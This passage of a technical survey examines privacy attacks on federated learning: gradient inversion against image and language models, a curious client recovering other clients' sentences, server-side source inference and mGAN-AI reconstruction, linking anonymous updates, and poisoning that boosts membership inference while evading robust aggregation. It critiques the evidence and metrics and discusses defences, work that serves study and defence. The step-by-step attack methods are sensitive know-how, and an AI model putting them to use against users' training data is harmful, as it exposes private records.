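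Adapters still leak some data. Guo and colleagues recovered low-resolution images fairly well from LoRA gradients but failed on full-size photographs. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, trace part of the difficulty to the order of image patches. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, and with so few gradients, the same patches in the wrong order can match the gradients almost as well. They gave every layer trainable parameters that encode each patch's position, and the gradients of these parameters show where the patches belong. This improved the reconstruction of single CIFAR-10 images by 10 decibels, equivalent to cutting the squared error to a tenth. The server follows the protocol, but it has to choose this unusual design and the clients have to accept it. The attack also uses an image generator that the researchers trained on similar pictures.

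*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) instead assumes a malicious server. The clients train honestly, but on a model that the server has rigged. Language models add a position code to each token's vector. The rigged codes contain entries of about 100, while the token's own values lie between −1 and 1. Each sentence position has its large entries in different places, so one position dominates each column of the gradient for *B*. The server can then recover that position's token by dividing the column by a known constant and subtracting the code.

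A rank of *r* exposes at most *r* tokens per adapted matrix, so the server combines several layers. With a rank of four and four layers, Sami and colleagues recovered 16-token sentences almost perfectly from three of the four models they tested. They recovered at least 97.8% of tokens from batches of eight sentences, and between 42% and 52% from batches of 64. The rigged model is useless for its official task, so a client that checked its accuracy might notice, but the server already has the text after one round.

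### A client that recovers other clients' sentences

All these attackers are servers. A client sees only the combined update, which in a language model usually contains more tokens than DAGER can handle. Shrikanth and colleagues found a way for an honest-but-curious client to overcome this limit.

Let *K* equal clients take part in a round with learning rate *η*. The attacker computes the average gradient *G* = (*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₊₁)/*η* from two successive models and removes its own gradient *g*ₐ:

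*R* = (*KG* − *g*ₐ) / (*K* − 1)

The remainder *R* is the average gradient of all the other clients. The attacker then proceeds as follows:

1. It lists the tokens that occur in *R* from the non-zero rows of the embedding table.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. The gradient of the model's output layer contains, for each token, traces of the text that preceded it. The attacker prefers tokens whose traces match the sentence so far and which also read naturally.
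3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced. A real sentence should appear in *R* at the same strength for each of its tokens, so the attacker rejects candidates whose tokens disagree.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from *R* and starts again. Shrikanth and colleagues call this peeling, and it uncovers sentences whose traces were too faint before.

In one test, the remainder combined four clients' gradients, each from 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The total was up to 2,048 tokens, 2.7 times the hidden dimension. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences word for word, and seven more passes recovered another 49, with no false positives. Shrikanth and colleagues give 80.2% of sentences as their headline result for averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, but the attack did better in some tests,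 recovering 123 of 128 sentences from emails in the same set-up. DAGER and two other attacks recovered none exactly, though exact matching is a harsh test for DAGER, which can't recover a sentence's last token and so fails even when it gets every other token right.

The attack weakens as more text enters the average. With 512 short sentences it recovered just over 40%, and with much larger totals it recovered almost none. It was also less reliable on longer sentences. In a test on emails, a third of the accepted 96-token sentences were wrong. A Gboard round with 6,500 phones and a single 16-token sentence on each would contain 104,000 tokens, about 135 times the hidden dimension of the smallest model tested. A few institutions jointly training a model on small batches of text are much more exposed.

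The attack also assumes that each client sends one raw gradient for the whole model, computed from the same shared parameters, and that the server takes a plain or weighted average of these gradients. Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery did not change in 20 set-ups with different numbers of local steps and learning rates. This is surprising, since later steps use different parameters, and it may hold only while local training changes the model very little. The full attack requires a model in which two parts of each layer work in parallel, as in Pythia and GPT-J. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were right. Adding noise to the gradients stopped the attack at every noise level tested. Using the Adam optimiser at the server also stopped it, although an attacker who allowed for Adam might do better.

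Even a perfect reconstruction does not show which client wrote a sentence, because *R* is an average over all the other clients. The attacker can attribute the sentence only if there is just one other client, or if the text identifies the writer, as an email signature would.

### Which client holds the record?

A server that sees individual updates can try to answer this question with a source inference attack. It adds each client's update to the shared model to obtain that client's local model, then measures each local model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so the client whose model has the smallest loss is the most likely source. If three hospitals' models have losses of 0.9, 0.2 and 1.1 on a patient's file, the server picks the second hospital.

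This method, by Hu and colleagues, assumes that exactly one client holds the record. If none does, the server still picks the client with the smallest loss, and if two do, it finds only one of them. The method also requires the exact record, whereas a real attacker may have only other data about the same person.

The subject-level attack by Suri and colleagues, described earlier, drops that last requirement. The attacker has samples that resemble a person's data, such as other pages in the same handwriting. One version counts how many of these samples have a loss below a threshold in the finished model. Another adds up the samples' losses after each round and counts how often the total falls, since it should fall more steadily for people whose data the clients are using. To set the thresholds, the attacker must already know whether some people participated. Knowing this for five people was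 enough to reach an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 0.8. The attack was weaker on lines from Shakespeare's plays, where different speakers' data look much alike. Because it examines only the shared model, it reveals that some client holds the person's data, but not which one.

In *Subject Data Auditing via Source Inference Attack in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Li, Arazzi and colleagues (2024) combined the two ideas to find which clients, if any, hold a given person's data. The server trains a set of practice models, half of them partly on the person's data and half only on other people's. It then runs further samples from the person through these models and trains a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart by the internal representations they produce. The server applies this classifier to each client's local model in the first round, because once it has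 averaged the models, every client starts from parameters that already reflect the person's data.

With ten clients, the attack's accuracy, averaged across 50 people, reached 0.88 on the best of three datasets. It worked best where people's data differed most. The server needs a good deal of information beforehand, including the clients' training settings and separate data from both the target and other people. A hospital network's coordinator might have such data, but a keyboard app's operator would probably find it harder to get for a chosen user.

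## How did the INFOCOM 2019 attack reconstruct one client's data?

In a paper for the networking conference INFOCOM 2019, Wang and colleagues described mGAN-AI ("multi-task GAN for Auxiliary Identification"), an attack meant to let the server produce pictures resembling a chosen client's data. Unlike source inference, which starts from data the server already has, mGAN-AI requires none of the client's data beforehand.

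The INFOCOM 2019 paper defines a client's private information as whatever distinguishes its data from everyone else's. If many clients hold handwritten 7s and one person's 7s lean sharply to the left, that slant is private information, which a generic 7 wouldn't reveal. The attack therefore aims to reproduce the slant as well as the general shape of a 7. It doesn't have to copy any particular image, since a generator that has learned the slant can also produce 7s that the person never wrote.

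### Training a GAN without the victim's images

In a GAN, the generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image, and the discriminator *D* outputs the probability that an image is real. Training seeks

min over *G*, max over *D* of E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

where *x* is a real image and E is an average. If the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the sum is −0.33. If the generator improves until its images get 0.5, the sum falls to −0.80. Training alternates between the two networks, ideally until generated images are indistinguishable from real ones.

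The discriminator normally trains on real examples of what the generator should imitate, but the server has none of the victim's images. However, the victim trains the shared model on those images and sends the server the resulting update. If the discriminator has the same layers as the shared model, the server can add the update to it, which has the same effect on those layers as training them on the victim's images.

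The victim trains those layers only to classify images. To make them useful for a GAN, Wang and colleagues replaced the output layer with one that performs three tasks:

| Task | Output | Where the training signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Probability that the image is real | Real images from an auxiliary dataset, compared with generated ones |
| Category | Probability of each class | The clients' own training of the shared model |
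| Identity | Probability that the image is the victim's | Synthetic "representatives" of the victim's data, compared with those of other clients |

For the auxiliary dataset, they suggest the test set that a server would keep anyway to monitor the model's accuracy.

Write *D*ᵣ and *D*ᵢ for the reality and identity outputs. The losses are

*L*(real) = −E[log *D*ᵣ(auxiliary image)] − E[log(1 − *D*ᵣ(generated image))]

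*L*(identity) = −E[log *D*ᵢ(victim's representative)] − E[log(1 − *D*ᵢ(other client's representative))]

*L*(category) = cross-entropy between the predicted class of a generated image and the class the server requested

The discriminator minimises *L*(real) + *L*(identity). The generator minimises *L*(category) − *L*(real) + *L*(identity), so it learns to produce images that look real, belong to the requested class and appear to be the victim's. (The published formulas omit the minus signs in the first two losses, without which minimising them would train the discriminator to be wrong. They also leave generated images out of the identity loss, although the generator can learn from that loss only if it includes them.)

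### Fitting images to an update

The representatives are images that would have produced roughly the same update as the client's real data. Aono and colleagues' division method inspired this step, but it works only for a single example and a fully connected network. Wang and colleagues search for the images instead. For client *k* with update *u*ₖ, the server starts from random noise and looks for a set of images *X* that minimises

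‖*u*ₖ − *u*(*X*)‖ + *λ* · TV(*X*), where *u*(*X*) = −*γ* ∇*L*(*X*; *w*ₜ)

Here *u*(*X*) is the update that the candidate images would produce on the current model *w*ₜ, and *γ* adjusts its scale. The second term is the total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(*X*) = Σ ((*x*ᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)² + (*x*ᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − *x*ᵢ,ⱼ)²)^*β*

The sum runs over all pixels, where *i* is the row and *j* is the column. With *β* = 1.25, the value used in the attack, a pixel of 0.5 whose right and lower neighbours are both 0.6 adds 0.0075. A pixel of 0.1 with neighbours of 0.9 and 0.8 adds 1.17, about 155 times as much. The penalty therefore discourages speckled images, which can match an update without resembling any photograph. The penalty's weight *λ* is small, at 0.00015.

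This is gradient inversion, published before the method had that name. Six months later, Zhu and colleagues described their own algorithm as the first to obtain private training data from shared gradients. Both teams used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, but Zhu and colleagues sought the exact training examples, without a generator or an auxiliary dataset. Wang and colleagues used the fitted images only as training data for the identity task. They do not explain how the server chooses the labels it needs to compute the loss on these images.

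The formula also treats each update as a single gradient. Guo and colleagues' tests with several passes of local training showed that this makes reconstructions much worse when clients take many training steps before sending an update.

### The passive attack

In the passive version, the server is honest-but-curious. In each round *t* it does the following:

1. It sends *w*ₜ to the clients, collects their updates and averages them as usual.
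2. It sets the discriminator's shared layers to *w*ₜ + *u*ᵥ, where *u*ᵥ is the victim's update.
3. It computes representatives for every client and labels them "victim" or "other".
4. It generates a batch of images.
5. It trains the discriminator on the auxiliary images, the generated images and the representatives.
6. It trains the generator against the updated discriminator.

Step 2 keeps the discriminator up to date and biases it towards the victim, but it also overwrites what the discriminator had learned about generated images. The server compensates by training the discriminator for more passes in later rounds. The attack stops when federated training ends, or when the shared model assigns enough of the generated images to the right class. Meeting the second condition shows that the images are recognisable, but not that they resemble the victim's.

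Every client in this attack computes its update correctly, and all the leakage comes from these updates. The server distributes the same model as it would without the attack, so the clients have no way to detect the attack.

Step 3 takes a lot of computation, because the server has to run a separate search for each client in every round. The attack also requires the victim to take part repeatedly. It would therefore work much better against a few institutions that all join every round than against a system like Gboard's, where thousands of phones join each round and few return often.

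### The active attack

In the active version, the server isolates the victim from the other clients by sending it a separate copy of the model and applying only the victim's updates to that copy. The copy shares weights with the discriminator, so when the victim trains the copy on its private images, it also trains the discriminator on them.

The server no longer needs the identity task or the representatives, because every update now comes from the victim. It also avoids the errors that the fitting step introduces. Wang and colleagues therefore expected sharper images with more distinctive features.

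The attack breaks the protocol, although it still involves no poisoning by a client. The victim might also be able to detect it. If the victim has data for only three of the ten digits, it would receive a model that had never trained on the other seven, and could notice this by testing the model on them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the shared model was slightly less accurate when the victim was isolated, perhaps because it no longer benefited from the victim's data, although they write that isolation has no negative effect on federated learning.

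### Rotated digits and faces with glasses

In the first experiment, ten clients trained an MNIST classifier. Each client held 100 images from three randomly chosen digits, so an average of three clients held each digit. Earlier attacks had assumed that only one client held each class, in which case the class alone would identify the victim.

The researchers then gave the victim a distinctive trait by rotating its digits with InfoGAN, a generative network that can synthesise digits at different angles, so the victim's private images were probably synthetic. They repeated the experiment until the victim had held each of the ten digits. The passive attack produced clearly rotated digits, which Wang and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from the victim's. They support this with rows of example images but report no measurement of the angle or of similarity to the originals.

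The second experiment used the AT&T face dataset, which has ten photographs each of 40 people. Ten clients trained a classifier to recognise the person in a photograph. The victim held pictures of people wearing glasses, while the other clients held pictures without glasses, including some of the same people. In the published example, the attack reproduced the faces of two people from the victim's data, both with glasses. The faces of people who appeared only in other clients' data came out badly distorted. Wang and colleagues take the distortion as evidence that the attack recovers only the victim's data.

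The glasses are better evidence of user-level leakage than the faces. Each class in this dataset is one person, so even an ordinary class representative would show that person's face. To add the glasses, the generator needed some information about the version of the person in the victim's photographs. That information may have come from the victim's update or from the auxiliary dataset. Wang and colleagues do not report which photographs the auxiliary dataset contained. If it included the same two people with glasses, the generator could have learned to draw the glasses from those photographs, with the update contributing much less.

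The paper doesn't report a simple control, which would have been to rerun the attack against a client whose pictures had no glasses. If the glasses then disappeared from the reconstructed images, the difference must have come from the victim's updates. Guo and colleagues' later experiment with random noise shows why generator-based attacks need such a control.

Both traits were also chosen to be conspicuous, and all of the victim's images shared them. A real client's data may differ from other people's in many small ways, and these experiments don't show whether the attack could find those differences.

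### What the inception scores measure

The paper's only numerical measure of image quality comes from a comparison on AT&T faces with 20 clients. One of the competing attacks was the earlier GAN attack by a malicious client. The other was model inversion, which starts from a noisy image and changes it until the model confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Wang and colleagues generated 400 images with each attack and calculated inception scores:

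| Images | Inception score |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 1.55 ± 0.04 |
| Active mGAN-AI | 1.61 ± 0.05 |
| Passive mGAN-AI | 1.42 ± 0.02 |
| Earlier GAN attack | 1.18 ± 0.03 |
| Model inversion | 1.01 ± 0.03 |

In the example images, model inversion produced blurs, and the earlier GAN attack didn't converge. The earlier attack also made the shared model's accuracy fall and swing widely, while the passive mGAN-AI attack left it unchanged. But the two GAN attackers had very different access. The server in mGAN-AI saw the victim's updates separately, while the malicious client in the earlier attack saw only an average over 20 clients.

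The scores themselves reveal little about privacy. To calculate one, a researcher runs each image through Inception, a network trained to recognise the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. For each image *x*, the network outputs a list of category probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*). Averaging these lists over all the images gives *p*(*y*), and the score is

exp(E[KL(*p*(*y*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*y*))])

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The score is high when the network is confident about each image and the images fall into many categories. It ranges from 1 to 1,000.

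This formula does not compare a generated image with the victim's data. If the server recovered one of the victim's photographs perfectly and submitted 400 copies, every list would equal the average, the divergence would be zero, and the score would be 1.00, slightly below that of the blurs from model inversion. The active attack's score of 1.61, against 1.55 for real photographs, therefore cannot mean that its images are more faithful than the originals. The ranges of the two scores also overlap.

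Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, had already warned that the score is misleading for images unlike those in ImageNet, and they cited its use on celebrity faces as an example of misuse. They calculated scores of about 63 to 66 for ImageNet photographs and 10 to 11 for CIFAR-10. Real AT&T faces score 1.55, barely above the minimum, which suggests that the network's categories capture almost no difference between them.

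The sample was also small. The usual procedure averages ten scores, each from 5,000 images, and Barratt and Sharma consider even 5,000 too few to estimate the frequencies of 1,000 categories. They found that switching between two versions of the network with nearly the same accuracy changed the CIFAR-10 score by 11.5%, which is more than the 9% gap between real photographs and the passive attack's images.

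### Did the attack recover actual training images?

Wang and colleagues conclude that a malicious server can reconstruct "the actual training samples", but in the same paragraph they write that the reconstructed samples "resemble" the victim's. The experiments support only the claim of resemblance. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, similarly reserve "sample reconstruction" for attacks that reveal what the training data were, and place mGAN-AI among attacks that infer information more speculatively.

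They still consider it a very viable threat to an individual client's privacy. They say it requires an auxiliary dataset, data that a GAN can synthesise, and clients whose data are mostly alike. On the last condition, clients may need to hold the same kind of image for one generator to cover them all, but the victim's images must differ from the rest in some way, or the identity task cannot be learned.

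Geiping and colleagues criticised the fitting step because the mGAN-AI experiments used a shallow network with a very large fully connected layer, which makes inversion easier. In the MNIST model, 12,544 numbers enter that layer for an image of 784 pixels, so a lot of detail about the image can survive.

They then tested the same basic method, Euclidean distance with L-BFGS, on single CIFAR-10 images, and allowed it 16 attempts per image. The table gives average reconstruction quality in decibels, where higher is better:

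| Method | Small network, untrained | Small network, trained | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance with L-BFGS | 46.3 | 13.2 | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| Geiping and colleagues' method | 18.0 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 14.0 |

The older method was nearly perfect on the small untrained network but, in their words, "completely fails" on the trained ResNet. They add that a GAN can't repair a representative that is too distorted. Their test left out the smoothness penalty, but that probably doesn't explain the failure, because removing the penalty from their own attack lowered its reconstruction quality by only 0.2 decibels.

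The poor quality of representatives on deeper networks can weaken only the passive version of mGAN-AI, because the active version doesn't use them. The passive attack uses representatives to train the identity task, but the generator never takes them as input, so even distorted ones might be enough if they preserve a trait as obvious as a rotation. The passive attack can also begin in the first round, when the network is untrained and fitting works best.

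The experiments suggest that a server that sees each client's updates separately can probably steer a generator towards an obvious trait of one client's images, at least with ten clients, small pictures and a suitable auxiliary dataset. The passive result matters most because it requires no poisoning or other deviation from the protocol. However, the server must be able to read each client's updates, which secure aggregation would prevent.

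### Measuring what a picture reveals about its owner

*Exploring User-level Gradient Inversion with a Diffusion Prior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack on individual users and evaluates it more suitably. The attack aims to produce one face that represents a user's whole batch of 30 photographs. The server starts with a random image and makes 30 slightly altered copies, for example by blurring them or changing their colours. It then adjusts the original image until the copies' combined gradient resembles the user's. A diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, keeps the result looking like a face. Because the server searches for one image instead of 30, the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the batch.

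The researchers tested the attack on 50 people from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with an untrained ResNet-18. They used automatic face-analysis tools to compare each result with the real person. These tools make mistakes on real photographs too, so the table includes their results on the originals:

| | Original photographs | Reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tool detected a face | 95% | 100% |
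| Gender correct | 94% | 71% |
| Race correct | 89% | 29% |
| Average error in age (years) | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Facial similarity to the user's photographs | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Every reconstruction contained a detectable face, but the tools assigned most of the faces the wrong race. Two older attacks that usually produced unrecognisable images did no worse on most attributes other than gender. A realistic image can therefore reveal less about the victim than an unrealistic one, and measures of realism such as the inception score would not show this.

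Pixel-by-pixel comparison was also misleading. Li and colleagues matched each reconstruction to its closest original and measured the squared error between them. By this measure, the older attacks' distorted images were closer to the originals than the user's own photographs were to one another. Li and colleagues found a measure of perceptual similarity more reliable, and they call for privacy metrics that agree better with human judgement.

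Their method is also likely to lose details that appear in only one photograph in a varied batch, because the best single image for the batch tends towards an average. The diffusion model can also invent details, particularly near the end of the process.

### When updates arrive without names

Both versions of mGAN-AI require the server to recognise the victim's updates in every round. Clients could try to prevent this by sending updates anonymously, as McMahan and colleagues had suggested. *Analyzing User-Level Privacy Attack Against Federated Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a journal extension by most of the same team, addresses this defence by adding a preliminary step that links anonymous updates to the clients that sent them.

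The server computes representatives from each anonymous update, then compares them using a siamese network, which passes two inputs through the same layers and measures how similar the outputs are. Song and colleagues' network combines an identification model, which predicts which client an input belongs to, with a verification model, which predicts whether two inputs belong to the same client. Once the server has linked the victim's updates, it can run mGAN-AI as before.

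Other researchers had already shown that updates can identify their senders. According to *Understanding and Controlling Deanonymization in Federated Learning* (2018), an attacker could re-identify people from updates to an image classifier at 19 to 175 times the rate of chance. Among 1,000 people, that would mean success rates of only 1.9% to 17.5%. The classes were everyday objects such as chairs and umbrellas, and the attack could work even with a single earlier example from the target.

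*Fingerprint Attack* (2023) tested systems in which a shuffler removes the clients' names before the server receives their updates. The attack clustered similar gradients and matched them in pairs to identify which came from the same client. Differential privacy was an effective defence, but it reduced the model's usefulness.

Linking updates from the same client is easier when clients' data differ more. *UnlinkableDFL* (2026) describes a system in which clients exchange parts of their models directly, over a network that hides the sender. In one test, a curious recipient had a full update from the first round and compared later updates with it. The recipient identified the sender of a full update with 95% to 99% accuracy when the data were non-IID, but with only about 44% accuracy when they were nearly IID. With very uneven data, sending a tenth of the model at a time reduced accuracy from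 97% to 52%, but the recipient could still group updates from the same unnamed sender with 78% accuracy. mGAN-AI needs only this grouping to reconstruct one client's data, although the server would still have to find out who that client is.

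## Can a poisoning client find out what other clients' data contain?

A poisoning client can change the shared model, and how the change affects other clients' training can reveal what data they hold. The client can't follow one victim's updates as the server in mGAN-AI does, because it sees only the shared model.

Suppose a malicious hospital has a patient's file and wants to know whether any other hospital is training on it. The attacker sends updates that make the shared model worse at classifying that file. If another hospital is training on the file with its correct label, that training reduces the error, but if no other hospital has the file, the error mostly remains.

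In this invented example, each poisoned update adds 0.50 to the model's loss on the file. Honest training then removes 60% of the loss if a client holds the file. If no client does, training on similar patients still removes 10%.

| | Before the attack | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another client holds the file | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| No other client holds it | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 1.28 |

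Before the attack, the losses differ by 0.03, which could mean only that one file is easier to classify than the other. After three rounds they differ by 0.96, and a threshold of 0.6 separates them. Poisoning helps because large errors produce the strongest response in training. A file that the model already classifies well produces almost no gradient, so its presence in the training data is hard to detect.

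The attacker still doesn't learn which hospital holds the file, because the correction looks much the same whichever hospital made it.

### Gradient ascent

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, turned this idea into an attack called gradient ascent. For a candidate record *x* with loss *L*(*x*), the malicious client changes its local parameters as follows:

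*w* ← *w* + *γ* ∂*L*(*x*)/∂*w*

The attacker adds the gradient, with step size *γ*, whereas ordinary training subtracts it to reduce the loss. The attacker does this in every round, sends the result to the server each time, and can target many records at once.

To interpret the shared model's response, the attacker trains its own neural network. This network takes the shared model's loss, outputs and gradients on a record over several rounds and estimates the probability that the record is in the training data. In the main experiments, the attacker trained this network on records that it already knew were or weren't in the training data. For Texas100, a set of hospital discharge records in 100 classes, the attacker knew 4,000 training records, half as many as each client held.

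The tests used four clients and equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Dataset | Client that only observes | Client using gradient ascent | Honest-but-curious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Texas100 | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Purchase | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% |

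Poisoning raised the malicious client's accuracy by three to five percentage points. A server that read the updates without poisoning anything did at least as well. The server could also test each client separately, while the malicious client could learn only about the combined data of the other three clients.

The number of clients affected the accuracy of membership inference more than poisoning did. On CIFAR-100, a client that only observed was 89.0% accurate with two clients and 67.2% accurate with five. The attack is therefore most accurate with two clients, when the attacker also knows who holds the record.

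### Poisoning the data once

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that poisoning can increase leakage much more than this, even if the attacker acts only once. In the paper, several parties pool their data instead of using federated learning. The attacker is one of these parties. It contributes some poisoned records before training and can only query the finished model afterwards.

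For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels a record by a vote among the most similar training records. Suppose three neighbours vote. The attacker adds one copy of the target record with the right label, one copy with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. If the victim's data include the target, the three nearest records are the target and its two exact copies, so the right label wins by two votes to one. If they don't, the altered copy takes the third place and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty from the classifier's answer whether the victim's data include the target.

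Neural networks don't give as clear a result, but a similar method works. The attacker adds several copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The correctly labelled original then becomes an outlier, and outliers influence a model unusually strongly. Correctly labelled copies would not help, because the model would learn the record whether or not the victim held it.

In one example, a CIFAR-10 model was 99.99% to 100% confident that a picture showed a ship if the picture was in the training data, and 99.98% to 100% confident if it wasn't. After the attacker added 16 mislabelled copies of the picture, the model's confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% if the original was in the training data and 0% to 2.4% if it wasn't. Any confidence above 2.4% then indicated that the original was in the training data.

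Tramèr and colleagues measured how many members the attack identified while wrongly labeling only one non-member in 1,000 as a member. This is a stricter test than overall accuracy, which can be high even when few of the attacker's positive answers can be trusted.

| Images attacked | Members found without poisoning | Members found with poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, 8 mislabelled copies each | 7% | 59% |
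| The 5% hardest to attack, 4 copies each | 0.1% | 43% |
| All of the other party's images, half of the training data poisoned | 9% | 16% |

Eight copies made up about 0.03% of the training data. The second row shows that poisoning most endangers people whose records are typical and who would otherwise be at little risk from membership inference. Poisoning made little difference for images that were already easy to attack.

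It hardly mattered which wrong label the attacker chose, as long as all copies shared it. At low error rates, four copies with four different wrong labels worked worse than no poisoning, because they taught the model to spread its confidence over many classes. The attacker also didn't need the exact image. Starting from a similar-looking picture reduced the share of members found by a factor of less than 1.6.

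In the untargeted version, shown in the last row, the attacker supplied as much data as the victim and gave all of it the same label. When the attack identified half of the victim's images, poisoning cut the share of non-members it wrongly identified as training data from 24% to 3%. There were only two parties, so every record the attacker correctly identified belonged to the victim. With more parties, the attacker learns only that one of the others contributed the record.

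### Hiding the poison in federated learning

Tramèr and colleagues did not try to disguise the poisoned records. In federated learning, an update computed only from mislabelled records tends to point in an unusual direction, so a robust aggregation rule may discard it. AgrEvader, an attack from 2023, mixes in gradients from correctly labelled records to keep the combined update close to honest clients' updates in Euclidean distance.

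Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, designed a successor called FedPoisonMIA, which uses angles instead of distances. The attacker starts with 300 records to test and another 300 from which it can choose a mask. It then does the following:

1. It gives each test record a random wrong label and computes the attack gradient *a*.
2. It picks 30 correctly labelled records from the other set and computes the mask gradient *m*.
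3. It adjusts the strength *α* of the attack gradient.
4. It sends the combined gradient *u* = *αa* + *m* to the server.

The attacker wants *u* to point as far away from some honest gradient as it can without standing out. If *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ are honest gradients and ∠ is the angle between two gradients, the limit is

maxᵢ ∠(*u*, *g*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ,ⱼ ∠(*g*ᵢ, *g*ⱼ)

This is the Min-Max constraint with angles instead of distances. Checking every possible set of 30 mask records would take too long, so the attacker starts with none and repeatedly adds the record that increases the angle most without exceeding the limit. The attacker then keeps these records fixed while adjusting *α*.

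For example, suppose three honest gradients point at 0°, 20° and 50°, so the largest angle between any two is 50°. The attack gradient points at 120°, and a mask gradient of the same length points at 10°. At full strength (*α* = 1), the combination points at 65°, which is more than 50° from the first honest gradient and so breaks the limit. With *α* = 0.68, the combination points at just under 50° and stays within the limit.

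Once the other clients have trained, the attacker checks whether the shared model classifies the test records correctly. If it does so despite the wrong labels, the attacker concludes that some honest client holds the record. On Texas100 with IID data, Mo and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Attack | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Mo and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 64.3% | 58.3% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
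| Gradient ascent | 82.6% | 82.0% | 81.0% | 76.6% |
| AgrEvader | 80.4% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 74.1% |
| FedPoisonMIA | 89.7% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 80.3% |

The median and trimmed mean hardly reduced FedPoisonMIA's accuracy on this dataset. (The paper's text gives 89.13% under the median, but its table gives 91.3%.) They helped more on CIFAR-10, where the attack's accuracy fell from 91.3% under plain averaging to 75.3% under the median.

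Mo and colleagues say the carefully chosen mask helps the poison evade robust rules. But in a separate comparison on Texas100, choosing the mask this way instead of at random raised accuracy from 77.1% to 88.4% under plain averaging, which doesn't filter anything. The chosen mask must therefore also make the poison itself more effective, perhaps because it interferes less with the attack gradient.

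### How much do these accuracies mean?

By default, Mo and colleagues' tests had ten clients, one of them malicious, and the malicious client could see every honest gradient, which a real client can't. When they tested attackers who saw only their own clients' gradients, accuracy on Texas100 under plain averaging was still 84.3%. But that test had ten malicious clients among 50, twice the default share, which may have made up for some of the missing information.

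The attack's accuracy fell when Mo and colleagues increased the total number of clients from 8 to 30, which diluted the single attacker's update, and when the attacker tested more records at once. With three malicious clients among ten, accuracy rose to nearly 100% under plain averaging and the trimmed mean. These experiments were much smaller than a keyboard app's network, where one phone among thousands would have to shift the model's loss noticeably for the attack to work.

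The accuracy figures also come from the attack's best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify without already knowing the answers. Even an attacker who guessed by flipping a coin for each of 300 records in each of 800 rounds would typically be right about 59% of the time in the best round. Successive rounds of real training resemble one another, so choosing the best round probably inflates accuracy by less than that. It could still account for some of the passive attack's 58% to 64%, but it can't explain an accuracy of 90%.

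Finally, the attacker must already have the candidate record and know its correct label, so the attack can't discover new records. For Texas100, that means having a discharge record with 6,170 yes-or-no entries. An insurer or another hospital that treated the patient might have something like it. The attack also doesn't show which of the nine honest clients holds the record. To find that out, the attacker would need to see each client's update separately, as the server does in source inference.

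### Filtering updates by angle

Mo and colleagues' defence, Angular Trimmed-mean, calculates each update's average angle to all the others, drops the 2*b* updates with the largest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. On Texas100 it cut FedPoisonMIA's accuracy only from 89.7% to 80.3%. It did better on CIFAR-10, reducing accuracy from 91.3% to 71.3%.

The earlier example with three honest gradients shows how such a filter can fail. The honest gradients at 0°, 20° and 50° make average angles of 39.9°, 26.6° and 26.7° with the other gradients, and the malicious one averages 26.6°. With *b* = 1, the server drops the honest updates at 0° and 50° and keeps the malicious one. A larger honest majority would make this outcome less likely, but the attack aims for it. The "scapegoat" in the paper's title is the honest client whose update the server discards.

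The evidence for the defence is also uneven. In the comparison of mask choices, FedPoisonMIA reached 88.0% against it on the same dataset, compared with 80.3% in the main results. On non-IID images of facial expressions, the attack reached 80.6% against the new defence but only 76.6% against the ordinary median. Mo and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and repeatedly blended the malicious update with the most distant honest one until it passed the filter. That attacker did worse than FedPoisonMIA, at 74.3% on Texas100, so the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against a stronger attack designed to beat it.

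### Following the poison over time

Luan, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning-Assisted Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, study an attacker with fewer advantages. The malicious clients can only observe the model's predictions and know nothing about its internals or the honest clients' training data. They poison the model and track how its prediction for each candidate record changes over time. If an honest client is training on the record, the prediction should be harder to change. An unsupervised model then separates likely members from non-members, so unlike in Nasr and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker needs no examples of known members.

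Luan and colleagues report that their attack is about as accurate as most existing ones and evades two representative defences. Their own defence, a modified form of randomised response (deliberately making some answers random), detects the attack and reduces its accuracy. Like FedPoisonMIA, the attack can show that an honest client used a record, but not which client.

### From single records to general properties

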